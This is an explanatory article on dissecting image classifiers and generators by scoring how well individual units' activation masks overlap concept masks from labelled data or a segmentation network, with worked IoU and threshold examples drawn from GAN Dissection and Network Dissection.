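# Finding the units that encode visual concepts in image generators by matching activations to a concept detector

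## What it means for a unit in an image generator to encode a concept

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, or a text prompt and random noise, into a picture. It does this through a chain of layers, each holding thousands of intermediate numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any of those numbers should mean. Since 2018 researchers have found that some of them rise and fall with recognisable things in the finished picture, such as trees, doors or sofas. To find the ones that correspond to trees, researchers generate many images, use a second program to mark where the trees are in each, and search the generator for internal parts that are active in the same places.

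Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) developed this procedure for generators in *GAN Dissection*, adapting a method that some of them had built a year earlier for image classifiers. On the paper's project page, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) motivate the work by noting that a computer could draw a scene either by composing it from known objects or by memorising an image and replaying it. If one internal part helps draw trees of many shapes and colours, that counts in favour of composition.

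### From random numbers to an image

The generators in this early work come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). Training a GAN involves two networks. The generator G maps a list of random numbers, z, to an image. The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than from G. During training, D learns to tell the two apart and G learns to make that harder. Afterwards, engineers usually discard D and keep only G.

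Most of the experiments in *GAN Dissection* use Progressive GAN, a generator that Karras, Aila and colleagues built at Nvidia and described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). In the largest version, the input z is a list of 512 numbers, which the first layer turns into 512 grids of 4 by 4 numbers. After one more layer at that size, the network doubles each grid to 8 by 8 by copying every number into a block of four, and two further layers rework the result. The doubling continues up to 1,024 by 1,024, while the number of grids falls from 512 to 16. A last layer merges those 16 into three, which are the red, green and blue channels of the picture.

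A unit is one channel of a layer. *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (Zhou, 2021) uses the word for a single convolutional filter, the small set of weights that produces the channel. The layer applies the filter at every position. At each one, it computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values in a neighbourhood of, typically, 3 by 3 cells, then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation at that position. The grid of activations that a unit produces for one image is its feature map.

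The layers preserve the layout of the grid, so a cell in the upper left of a feature map mainly affects the upper left of the picture. The correspondence is coarse, though. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies versions of Progressive GAN that draw 256-by-256-pixel pictures. One of the layers it focuses on, layer4, has 512 units, each with an 8-by-8 feature map, so each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square. A feature map at that layer can place a tree to the left of a church, but it can't show the outline of its branches.

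GANs are no longer the leading design. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion transformers as now among the strongest text-to-image generators. These start from noise and refine it over a series of steps. The network that performs each step handles the image as a set of vectors called tokens. The terms above still apply, because each image token belongs to one cell of a grid over the picture, so a single channel read across all the tokens gives a feature map. There is now a separate map for each step as well as for each layer.

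### Containing information and encoding it

Suppose one cuts the generator in two at some layer. Write h for everything up to and including that layer, f for everything after it, and r for the full set of activations at the cut. Then

r = h(z) and x = f(r),

where x is the finished image. Because f computes the picture from r and from nothing else, r must contain all the information about the trees in that picture. (One could always recover it by running f and looking at the result.) Bau and colleagues therefore set aside the question of whether a layer has information about trees. The answer is yes before any experiment, for every layer, and by the same reasoning for the 512 random numbers at the start.

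What remains open is the form the information takes. In the notation of *GAN Dissection*, let P be a set of positions on the grid, U a set of units, and Ū all the other units of the layer. The question is whether the activations at P split into two parts,

r at P = (r of the units in U, r of the units in Ū),

such that the drawing of a tree at P depends mainly on the first part and hardly at all on the second. If such a split exists and U is small, the layer represents trees explicitly, and one can point to the units that do it. If there is no such split, the information is still all there, spread over the layer in a way that no short list of units captures.

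Two layers can contain the same information even if only one of them has a unit for a particular concept. Suppose t is high where there should be a tree, and b is high where there should be a building. In one network, unit 1 carries t and unit 2 carries b. In another, unit 1 carries t + b and unit 2 carries t − b. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so in the second network it can recover t as half the sum of the two units and b as half their difference, and draw the same pictures. But a search for a tree unit succeeds only in the first network. In the second, unit 1 is active on both trees and buildings.

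Training does not require a GAN's units to match concepts one to one. In *Network Dissection*, the paper on classifiers that introduced the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe an ideal code in which each variable matches exactly one concept a person would recognise. They expected real networks to fall short of this ideal, with a concept often aligning with a combination of several units. How close generators come has to be measured, and it varies between layers of the same network. In *GAN Dissection*, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, while the middle layers had many.

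The claim that a unit encodes trees also applies only to a particular range of images. Some GANs take a condition as a second input, such as a class number or a cluster of similar pictures, and their units can be examined separately under each condition. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports such a test on a layer of 1,024 units. Between conditions, 663 units changed meaning in a generator conditioned on clusters, and 562 did in one conditioned on ordinary class labels. Other units kept their concept, notably those for water and sky. The counts may overstate some of the switching, since a unit can hardly be identified as a tree unit under a condition that yields no trees. Even so, a unit's label in these generators is safest when reported with the condition under which it was measured.

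Diffusion models complicate the argument further because the prompt enters again at every step, and the unfinished image passes from one step to the next outside any single layer. One layer at one step need not contain everything about the final image, so researchers must show that the information is there.

### Why a tree unit does not detect trees

The method began with classifiers, and much of its vocabulary comes from that work. A classifier takes a photograph as input and outputs a label such as "ski resort." A unit that is active on the trees in the photograph is responding to trees that were already in the input, so it is fair to call it a tree detector.

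Unlike an image classifier, a generator computes its activations before the image exists. Bau and colleagues illustrate this in their 2020 paper with unit 381 of a network that draws kitchens. The unit is active where lampshades appear, but it cannot be detecting them because they have not been drawn yet. It is part of the computation that draws them. Papers in this field, including that one, still loosely call such units "object detectors", but it is clearer to reserve "detector" for the separate program that inspects the finished image.

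Researchers can score a classifier's units using photographs that people have already labelled by hand. A generator produces new pictures that have no labels, so an automatic procedure has to label them. Any mistakes in that labelling affect the units' scores.

A mismatch between a unit's activation and its concept means something different in a generator than in a classifier. If a classifier's tree unit is active on a patch of green carpet, the unit has falsely detected a tree. When a generator's tree unit is active but the concept detector finds no tree, later layers may have overridden the unit's usual contribution, or the detector may have missed a tree that is there.

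Despite these complications, generators have the large advantage that their output is a picture, so a researcher can change a unit and see what happens to the trees.

### Masks and their overlap

A concept detector is any automatic procedure that determines whether, and if possible where, a concept appears in an image. The usual choice is a segmentation network, a separate neural network that assigns every pixel to a class such as tree, sky or building. For a single concept, its output can be reduced to a mask, which records whether each pixel belongs to that concept.

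The researcher also makes a mask for the unit. The unit's feature map is a small grid of numbers, so the researcher first enlarges it to the size of the picture, filling in values between the grid points, and then marks every pixel where the value exceeds a fixed threshold. Both masks now cover the same picture at the same size, so the researcher can count the pixels where they agree.

The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0, for masks that don't overlap, to 1, for identical masks. Suppose that over many generated images, trees cover 10% of all pixels, a unit's mask covers 8%, and the two overlap on 5%. At least one mask covers 10 + 8 − 5 = 13% of the pixels, so the IoU is 5/13, or about 0.38. That would be a good result, since *GAN Dissection*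 treats 0.34, the score of a unit that matches dining tables, as high.

IoU leaves out the pixels that neither mask covers. If those pixels counted as agreement, a unit that was never active would agree with the tree mask on 90% of pixels, because the tree mask covers only 10%. The unit in the example would score only slightly higher, at 92%, which includes the 5% of pixels that both masks cover and the 87% that neither does. With IoU, the inactive unit scores 0.

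If the unit's mask were placed independently of the trees, the shared area would be about 10% of 8%, or 0.8% of all pixels, and the IoU would be 0.8/17.2, just under 0.05. Chance alone therefore gives a score above zero, and that score rises as the areas get larger.

A mask much smaller than the concept cannot get a high IoU, however accurately it is placed. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues set the threshold so that each unit's mask covers only the top 1% of its activations. If trees cover 10% of the pixels, such a mask can reach an IoU of at most 0.10, even if it lies entirely on trees. This helps explain why the paper counts a unit as a match at an IoU of 0.04 or higher. *GAN Dissection* instead picks a threshold for each pairing of a unit with a concept, which allows larger masks and higher scores, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

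Both calculations pool the pixels of all the images before dividing the intersection by the union. A unit that is active on many pictures without trees therefore gets a lower score, because its active pixels in those pictures enlarge the union without adding to the intersection.

### The steps of the method

With these terms in place, the whole procedure takes six steps.

1. Generate: feed the generator many random inputs, and store the images together with the feature maps of the chosen layer.
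2. Detect: run the concept detector on every image to obtain a mask for each concept.
3. Threshold: enlarge each unit's feature map to the size of the image and turn it into a mask.
4. Compare: compute the IoU of every unit's mask with every concept's mask over the whole set of images.
5. Rank: sort the units by their IoU for a given concept, and label each unit with the concept it matches best.
6. Intervene: force the leading units to zero or to a high value, run the rest of the generator, and check whether the concept disappears or appears.

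The first five steps are now used well beyond GANs. *Stitch* (2025), which controls where objects appear in the output of diffusion transformers, uses nearly the same sequence to find the attention heads whose maps best cover the object in the prompt. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens.

The sixth step is needed because a high IoU shows only a correlation. A unit can be active wherever trees appear merely because it depends on the same earlier activations as the units that produce them, and switching it off would then not remove the trees. Any object also depends on several units at once, so a unit that contributes to trees may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one to appear.

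## Scoring the units of image classifiers against labelled pixels, 2014–2017

Before anyone scored units automatically, people named them by eye. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. Its 2.4 million training photographs were labelled only with the scene, not the objects in it. They compared it with a network of the same design trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 categories of object.

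To find out which objects the scene network relied on, the researchers took photographs in which people had already outlined every object. They deleted one object at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of the bedroom photographs, and the bookcase in 96% of the bookstore photographs. The network's classification evidently depended on a few characteristic objects, so it was plausible that some of its units responded to them.

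### Naming units by eye

Naming a unit requires knowing which part of a photograph it responds to. Each cell of a feature map depends on a limited region of the input, called its receptive field. In pool5, the last layer of the scene network that keeps a spatial grid, this region is theoretically a square 195 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of it affects each unit. For each unit, they picked the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch covered at a different position, spaced three pixels apart. They then ran the copies through the network to see where covering the image changed the unit's activation. The effective field in pool5 was about 72 pixels wide, well under half the theoretical width.

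They used these fields to crop the images to the regions that activated a unit, then showed the 60 strongest examples to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The worker wrote a word or phrase for what the regions had in common, marked the images that did not fit, and put the concept into one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check attention, they planted three images that did not belong, and a worker who missed them could not submit the task. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the phrase. The analysis included only units with precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer.

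Of the 256 units in pool5 of the scene network, 115 did not detect objects. Of the rest, 15 were active on buildings, nine on people and six on lamps, each of the six responding most to a particular type of lamp. The object network had 15 units for dogs. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling one scene from another. This fits the idea that training produces units for whatever helps with the task.

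Zhou and colleagues used the Jaccard index, also called IoU, to compare the regions that units picked out against hand-drawn outlines. But workers first had to name each unit in their own words, and the researchers then had to match those phrases to the dataset's categories by hand. This is slow for one network and impractical for dozens of large ones. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues first scored every unit against every concept on a long list, then named each unit after its best-scoring concept.

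### Broden, a dictionary made of labelled pixels

The list came from Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), a dataset they assembled for the purpose. It merges five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Its labels cover six kinds of concept.

| Kind of concept | Average images per class | Classes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
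| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | A program that names each pixel's colour |

The classes in the table add up to 1,376, while the published total is 1,197, probably because some words appear under more than one kind of concept. Most labels follow outlines that people drew around the labelled thing. Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, so scores for them don't measure whether a unit activates in the right part of the image.

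To combine the labels of five collections in Broden, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms so that each class corresponded to one English word. They ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", rejected 29 synonyms as too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as cat, leg and black.

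### From activations to a label

The scoring needs no training and no change to the network. It runs every Broden image through the classifier once and stores the feature map of each unit. Write a_k for the activation of unit k at any one position in any one image. The first step is to find the threshold T_k that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

Each unit has its own threshold, because one unit's activations may be ten times higher than another's, but that threshold is the same for every image and concept. In AlexNet, the classifier that Bau and colleagues used for most of their tests, the fifth and last convolutional layer (conv5) has feature maps of 13 by 13 cells. Half a percent of these 169 cells is 0.85, so on average less than one cell per image exceeds the threshold. A unit's mask is empty on many images and covers several cells on those that activate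 the unit strongly.

The second step enlarges the feature map to the size of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel an average of the four nearest cells, weighted towards the closer ones. The procedure places each cell at the centre of its receptive field. Stretching the grid to the edges of the image instead could shift the map, since the outermost cells need not be centred on the outermost pixels. A unit's mask will still be a few pixels off if the unit responds mainly to one side of its receptive field.

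Every pixel whose enlarged value reaches T_k goes into the unit's mask M_k(x) for image x. With L_c(x) for the labelled mask of concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over the dataset. More precisely, they run over the images that have at least one label of the same kind as c. The texture photographs have no object labels, so without this restriction a unit that was active on a dog in one of them would lose marks for an outline nobody had drawn.

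A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold should be judged against the small size of the masks, which limits the score for any large concept. A mask that covered 0.5% of the pixels at random would have an expected IoU below 0.005 with any concept, so the threshold is at least eight times the chance level, though taking the best of 1,197 comparisons makes a high score by chance more likely. The threshold is a convention, which later researchers have criticised. Bau and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

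The top-0.5% threshold has more influence on a unit's label. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it from 0.25% to 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. A stricter threshold missed some objects, and looser ones moved the labels towards colours, textures and large regions. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". Both labels are accurate for the horse unit, which is most active on horses but also fairly active on brown things in general.

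Bau and colleagues summarized each layer by its number of unique detectors. They gave each unit its top-ranked label and counted the different labels, so fifteen units labelled "building" would add only one to the count.

### Checking the labels with people

A label chosen by overlap score is only useful if people looking at the unit would agree with it, so Zhou and colleagues used Mechanical Turk again to check. They tested AlexNet trained on Places205, the same set of 205 scene categories. For each unit, raters saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were Broden labels from the automatic procedure, and others were descriptions that people had written earlier. Raters saw the two kinds in random order and did not know which was which.

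| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. Both percentages exclude the 62 units that had no confirmed human description. The automatic labels did badly at conv1, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden's vocabulary, since its words for colours and textures describe only a minority of what the lowest layer responds to.

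The quality of the automatic labels at conv5 also varied by type of concept. Raters accepted them for 75% of object units and 86% of scene units, compared with 90% and 81% for human descriptions. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the automatic labels, compared with 96% of the human ones. Object labels at conv5 are therefore fairly trustworthy, and texture labels much less so. Some of the disagreements are understandable. People described one conv4 unit as "windows" where the procedure gave "chequered", and another as "horizontal lines" where it gave "crosswalk".

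### Are single units special?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to name individual units. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had published evidence against that in 2013, reporting that individual high-level units were no more interpretable than random weighted sums of those units. If so, a unit that matches trees would not be special, because almost any mixture of the layer's units would also match some concept.

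Bau and colleagues considered two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in activation space correspond to concepts, so a unit matches a concept merely because it is one of those many directions. The second is that such matches are unusual, and training aligns concepts with individual units in particular. Replacing the units with random mixtures of them should leave the number of matching concepts about the same under the first hypothesis and reduce it under the second.

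The units t + b and t − b from the earlier example are a small version of this replacement. Dividing both by √2 makes the change a rotation by 45 degrees, with one channel flipped in sign. The experiment does the same in 256 dimensions. The network's output is g(f(x)), where f(x) is the activations of AlexNet's conv5 layer for image x and g is the rest of the network. The researchers drew an orthogonal matrix Q uniformly at random from all rotations of 256-dimensional space and multiplied the 256 activations at each grid position by Q. Every new channel is then a weighted sum of all the old ones.

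Nothing is lost, because the transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation exactly. Define a new upper part g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). Then

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)),

and the rotated network gives the same answer as the original for every image. Its unique detectors nonetheless fell by 80%. Smaller rotations, part of the way from the original units to Q, produced smaller falls, and the number went down as the angle grew.

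Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and saw a drop in both. The formula keeps accuracy constant by undoing the rotation, so it doesn't show whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations directly. To test this, they fixed the lower layers, reset the upper ones and retrained those with and without the rotation. Accuracy on scenes was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. How well a layer supports classification is evidently separate from how well its units match human concepts.

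Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), charts the results of one rotation by kind of concept. The learned units matched 72 concepts and the rotated units 18, a fall of 75%, slightly less than the published 80%. Objects fell from 32 to 5 and textures from 25 to 10, so the learned units' advantage is greatest for objects, which matter most in the later work on generators.

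Bau reads the result as an answer to advocates of distributed coding, the view, widespread in neuroscience, that concepts are represented by the joint activity of many neurons. In a dense enough code, a single neuron could look selective merely because any combination of neurons would. The experiment rules out that explanation for this layer of AlexNet. It does not show that single units match concepts best, because it compares them only with random combinations. Weights chosen to fit a concept might produce a better match than either, and later work on weighted combinations of units attempts this. The experiment also does not test whether the network uses the unit that matches "bed" when it classifies a room as a bedroom.

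Arbitrary directions still match 18 concepts, a quarter of the original count, so an IoU above 0.04 is not by itself evidence that a unit became specialized for that concept during training. Visual inspection is no more reliable. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture of units that looks like a consistent detector of heads in the images that activate it most strongly, although its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit.

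Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) later narrowed the finding considerably. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, they trace the special status of single units to the activation function, the nonlinear function applied after the weighted sum. AlexNet uses ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, turning negative numbers into zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. Reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers gives the same result whether it is done before or after ReLU. They prove that no other invertible linear change made before ReLU can be reproduced by a linear change made after it, so the result of a rotation that mixes units depends on whether it comes before or after ReLU. ReLU therefore makes the individual units preferred directions. A layer whose output passes through no such function has no preferred directions,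 so the rotation should do no harm there.

They reran the test on ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, and on two networks without an activation function at the layer's output, a modified ResNet-50 and a newer design called ConvNeXt. In the two networks without the function, the share of interpretable units did not fall when they rotated the layer. The argument for naming single units therefore applies to layers with ReLU or a similar function, and any other layer would need a separate argument. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers without removing them, is similar enough because it has the same symmetries as ReLU.

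### Which concepts appear, and where

Bau and colleagues used one measure for every network, so they could compare layers directly. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and more objects and parts appear by conv5. The units with valid human descriptions show the same pattern. According to Zhou and colleagues, 55 of the 57 such units at conv1 stood for colours or textures and two for objects. By conv3, 109 units stood for objects and 64 for textures. At conv5, 114 of the 194 stood for objects, 21 for scenes and 16 for parts. Layers near the input can only combine a small neighbourhood of pixels, so it makes sense that units for whole objects appear mostly in later layers.

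The number and kind of detectors depend on the training task as well as on depth. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, as the 2014 study would suggest, since a scene contains many objects. Bau and colleagues also tested networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order. These networks had many texture units and few object units. One that was trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because its input had no colour.

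Deeper network designs had more unique detectors, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. Zhou and colleagues list layer width as one of the biases of this count, because a wider layer has more chances to match a concept. Another design, VGG, had the most unique detectors per unit. Tripling AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 units to 768 added many concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, left accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%) but sharply reduced the number of detectors. The researchers suspect that it lets the layer's directions rotate more freely as the network learns, which would have much the same effect as their random matrix.

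A unit's label can also change as the network trains. Zhou and colleagues followed individual units and found one that matched roads before it matched cars, and another that went from roads to aeroplanes. When they trained the ImageNet network further on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. The other 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. All but eight of the 117 ended on a concept that resembled the old one in shape, texture, colour or type of object.

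### What the dictionary leaves out

The procedure can only return words that are in Broden. Bau and colleagues note that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept that is clear to people but absent from the labelled data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of the corner of a room, which is easy to see but awkward to name. A concept can also be more specific than the labels on the list. A unit that is active only on the legs of wooden stools would cover a small part of each area labelled "chair" and get a low IoU, however reliably it detected those legs. The method also misses groups of units that represent a concept jointly, because it scores units one at a time.

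A low score may mean that a unit responds to nothing in particular, or that nobody labelled the concept it responds to. The number of unique detectors does not distinguish these cases. Adding labelled concepts can identify some of the units that were missed, but only those that respond to concepts someone has thought to label.

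## Scanning a generator's layers with a segmentation network, 2018–2020

Generated images have no hand-drawn masks like Broden's, so for *GAN Dissection* Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network on the generator's output to produce them. The rest of the procedure stayed close to the one for classifiers, except for a new rule for setting thresholds.

Tete Xiao and colleagues had published the segmentation network in 2018. They trained it on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs that also supplied many of Broden's labels. It recognizes 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. People still supply the words and the outlines it learns from, but the network can label any number of new pictures. Bau, Zhu and colleagues note on the project page for their later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020), that a segmentation network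 also lets researchers test a classifier on its own training images. The network makes mistakes on generated pictures, but the scans below treat its masks as correct.

The generators were Progressive GANs, each trained on one type of scene from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene type. The photographs had no labels for the objects in them, such as ovens or chairs. In *Network Dissection*, the classifiers that learned without human labels had many texture units and few object units, so it was unclear whether a generator would have any object units.

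There was some reason to look at single units. According to Karras and colleagues, every layer except the last uses leaky ReLU, which makes the individual units preferred directions. The layers also rescale the activations at each position to a fixed overall length, but this affects all directions equally. *GAN Dissection* does not repeat the rotation test, so the evidence comparing units with random mixtures of them comes only from classifiers.

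### A threshold for each unit and concept

Write r↑_u for the feature map of unit u after enlargement to the size of the picture, and s_c(x) for the segmentation network's mask of concept c in picture x. With a threshold t, the score is

IoU(u, c) = E|(r↑_u > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r↑_u > t) ∨ s_c(x)|.

Here ∧ is the intersection of the two masks, ∨ is their union, the bars denote the number of pixels, and E is the average over random inputs, estimated in practice from a sample of 1,000 images. This is the score from *Network Dissection* with averages in place of sums.

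Where *Network Dissection* gave each unit one threshold for all concepts, Bau and colleagues choose one for every pairing of a unit with a concept:

t(u, c) = the t that maximises I(r↑_u > t; s_c(x)) / H(r↑_u > t, s_c(x)).

H is the joint entropy, the average number of bits needed to state whether a pixel lies in each of the two masks. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits saved because one mask helps to predict the other. I equals the sum of the two masks' entropies minus the joint entropy. The ratio I/H is 0 for independent masks and 1 for identical masks. (It is also 1 if one mask is the exact opposite of the other, but then the IoU is 0.) They set the threshold on a separate set of pictures to avoid fitting it to the ones used to compute the score.

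In the earlier example, trees cover 10% of all pixels. At one threshold, the unit's mask covers 8% of pixels and overlaps the trees on 5%. At a lower threshold, the mask grows to 15% and the overlap to 7%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in both masks | 5% | 7% |
| Pixels in the unit's mask only | 3% | 8% |
| Pixels in the tree mask only | 5% | 3% |
| Pixels in neither | 87% | 82% |
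| Entropy of the unit's mask | 0.4022 bits | 0.6098 bits |
| Entropy of the tree mask | 0.4690 bits | 0.4690 bits |
| Joint entropy | 0.7588 bits | 0.9466 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.1124 bits | 0.1322 bits |
| Mutual information / joint entropy | 0.148 | 0.140 |
| IoU | 0.385 | 0.389 |

The rule picks the higher threshold, although its IoU is slightly lower. The lower threshold adds 7% of all pixels to the mask, but only 2 of those 7 percentage points are trees. The mask at the lower threshold carries more information about trees, so a rule that maximised mutual information alone would have picked it. Dividing mutual information by the joint entropy penalises the extra non-tree pixels.

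Maximising IoU directly would give odd results for large concepts, because a mask that covers every pixel has an IoU equal to the concept's share of the picture. If ceilings filled half of all pixels, any unit could reach 0.5 for "ceiling" if its threshold were so low that every activation exceeded it. This mask contains no information about where the ceiling is, so its information ratio is 0.

Bau and colleagues count a unit only if its best IoU exceeds 0.05 and the two masks agree on more than 75% of pixels. The second condition matters mainly for large concepts. Two unrelated masks that each cover half the picture have an expected IoU of 0.33, well above 0.05, but agree on only 50% of pixels. For smaller concepts, the two conditions together are not very strict. A mask placed at random over 15% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.06 with the trees in the example and agree with them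 on 78% of pixels, so it would pass both. Barely meeting both conditions is therefore weak evidence that a unit encodes the concept, and some units may be in the published counts by chance.

### Reading a location off a coarse grid

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues give the layout of these 256-by-256-pixel generators. The last of the 15 convolutional layers only produces the colours, and the other 14 come in pairs:

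| Layers | Grid | Pixels covered by one cell | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4 by 4 | 64 by 64 | 512 |
| 3–4 | 8 by 8 | 32 by 32 | 512 |
| 5–6 | 16 by 16 | 16 by 16 | 512 |
| 7–8 | 32 by 32 | 8 by 8 | 256 |
| 9–10 | 64 by 64 | 4 by 4 | 128 |
| 11–12 | 128 by 128 | 2 by 2 | 64 |
| 13–14 | 256 by 256 | 1 by 1 | 32 |

At layer 4, a unit's activation map is a grid of only 64 numbers. The mask's smooth edges come from the bilinear interpolation used to enlarge this grid. Suppose a single cell is active and all its neighbours are at zero. If its activation is twice the threshold, the mask is a rounded patch of about 630 pixels. If it is four times the threshold, the patch is about 1,650 pixels, which is larger than a full cell. The size of a mask thus depends on how strongly the unit is active as well as on how far the object extends.

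The coarse grid also limits the score for small objects. If a door is 20 pixels wide and 40 tall, and a unit's mask is the single 32-by-32 cell centred on it, the masks share 640 of the 1,184 pixels they cover together. The IoU is therefore 0.54, even though the unit could not have located the door any better. A sofa or dining table spans several cells and loses less at the edges. A difference in score between a lamp unit and a sofa unit at the same layer therefore partly reflects the sizes of lamps and sofas.

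A cell can also affect pixels outside its own square, because the 3-by-3 filters of each later layer spread its influence by one cell in every direction. Over layers 5 to 14, these steps add up to 62 pixels on each side of a layer-4 cell, so one cell can affect a region 156 pixels wide, well over half the width of the picture. The design doesn't force an object to appear directly under the active cell, but a high IoU shows that it usually does.

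To find units for parts of objects, Bau and colleagues needed more part labels than the 29 in the segmentation network's vocabulary. They drew the smallest upright rectangle around each connected patch of an object class, then split the rectangle into top and bottom halves, and separately into left and right halves. This gave each of the 336 object classes four extra concepts (for chairs, these are chair-t, chair-b, chair-l and chair-r), adding 1,344 in total.

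This requires no extra labelling, but some halves are more meaningful than others. The top half of a chair is roughly its back, and the top half of a person is the head and chest. But the labels for the church generator also include the left and right halves of the sky. When sky stretches across the whole picture, as it often does, the left half of its rectangle is just the left half of the picture's upper region. A unit with that label may depend more on position than on sky.

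### Tables, sofas and the legs of stools

Unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables in the ten pictures that activate it most differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and how much is on them. This variety would be hard to explain with a fixed pattern of pixels, and Bau and colleagues take it as a sign that the generator uses something like the concept of a table. In a living-room generator, unit 37 of layer 4 matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

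Other units also match these objects. In the same layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 units, about one in eight, match sofas. The scan doesn't show whether the sofa units, for example, represent different kinds or positions of sofa or largely duplicate one another, because a list of IoU scores would look much the same in either case.

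The objects that units match depend on the scene. The kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies. On the project page, Bau and colleagues also describe a conference-room unit for business suits and four units in layer 4 of a church generator that match trees, domes, grass and towers. In layer 4, the kitchen generator's units match six kinds of object and 34 kinds of part, while the church generator's units match seven kinds of object and 13 kinds of part. Kitchens have more parts to match because they contain many fitted things with distinct tops, bottoms and sides.

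Generators trained without labels can therefore have many object and part units, unlike the 2017 classifiers trained without labels. The comparison isn't quite even, because Broden includes textures and the concept list for *GAN Dissection* doesn't. A generator unit that was active on stripes or dots would either get the label of an object that often has that pattern or not be counted.

### From the first layer to the last

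The generators are most informative in the middle. In the living-room generator, the first convolutional layer has no units that match whole objects and only two that match a part, both for the top half of the ceiling. Layer 4 has 86 units for objects, 149 for parts and ten for materials, which together are 48% of its units. Many units match objects and parts from layer 4 to layer 7, and the variety of objects is greatest between layers 4 and 6. From layer 10 on, units match materials, edges and colours. (The concept list of 2018 had no entries for edges or colours, so that part of the description presumably comes from looking at the pictures.)

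In AlexNet, a classifier, the number of object units instead increased up to the last convolutional layer. The layers closest to the pixels deal with colours and textures in both classifiers and generators, but the layers farthest from the pixels differ. A classifier's last layers lead to a decision about the scene, for which objects are useful evidence. A generator's first layer is one step away from 512 random numbers and has not yet turned them into separate representations of objects. Bau and colleagues call that layer entangled because its individual units don't correspond to objects.

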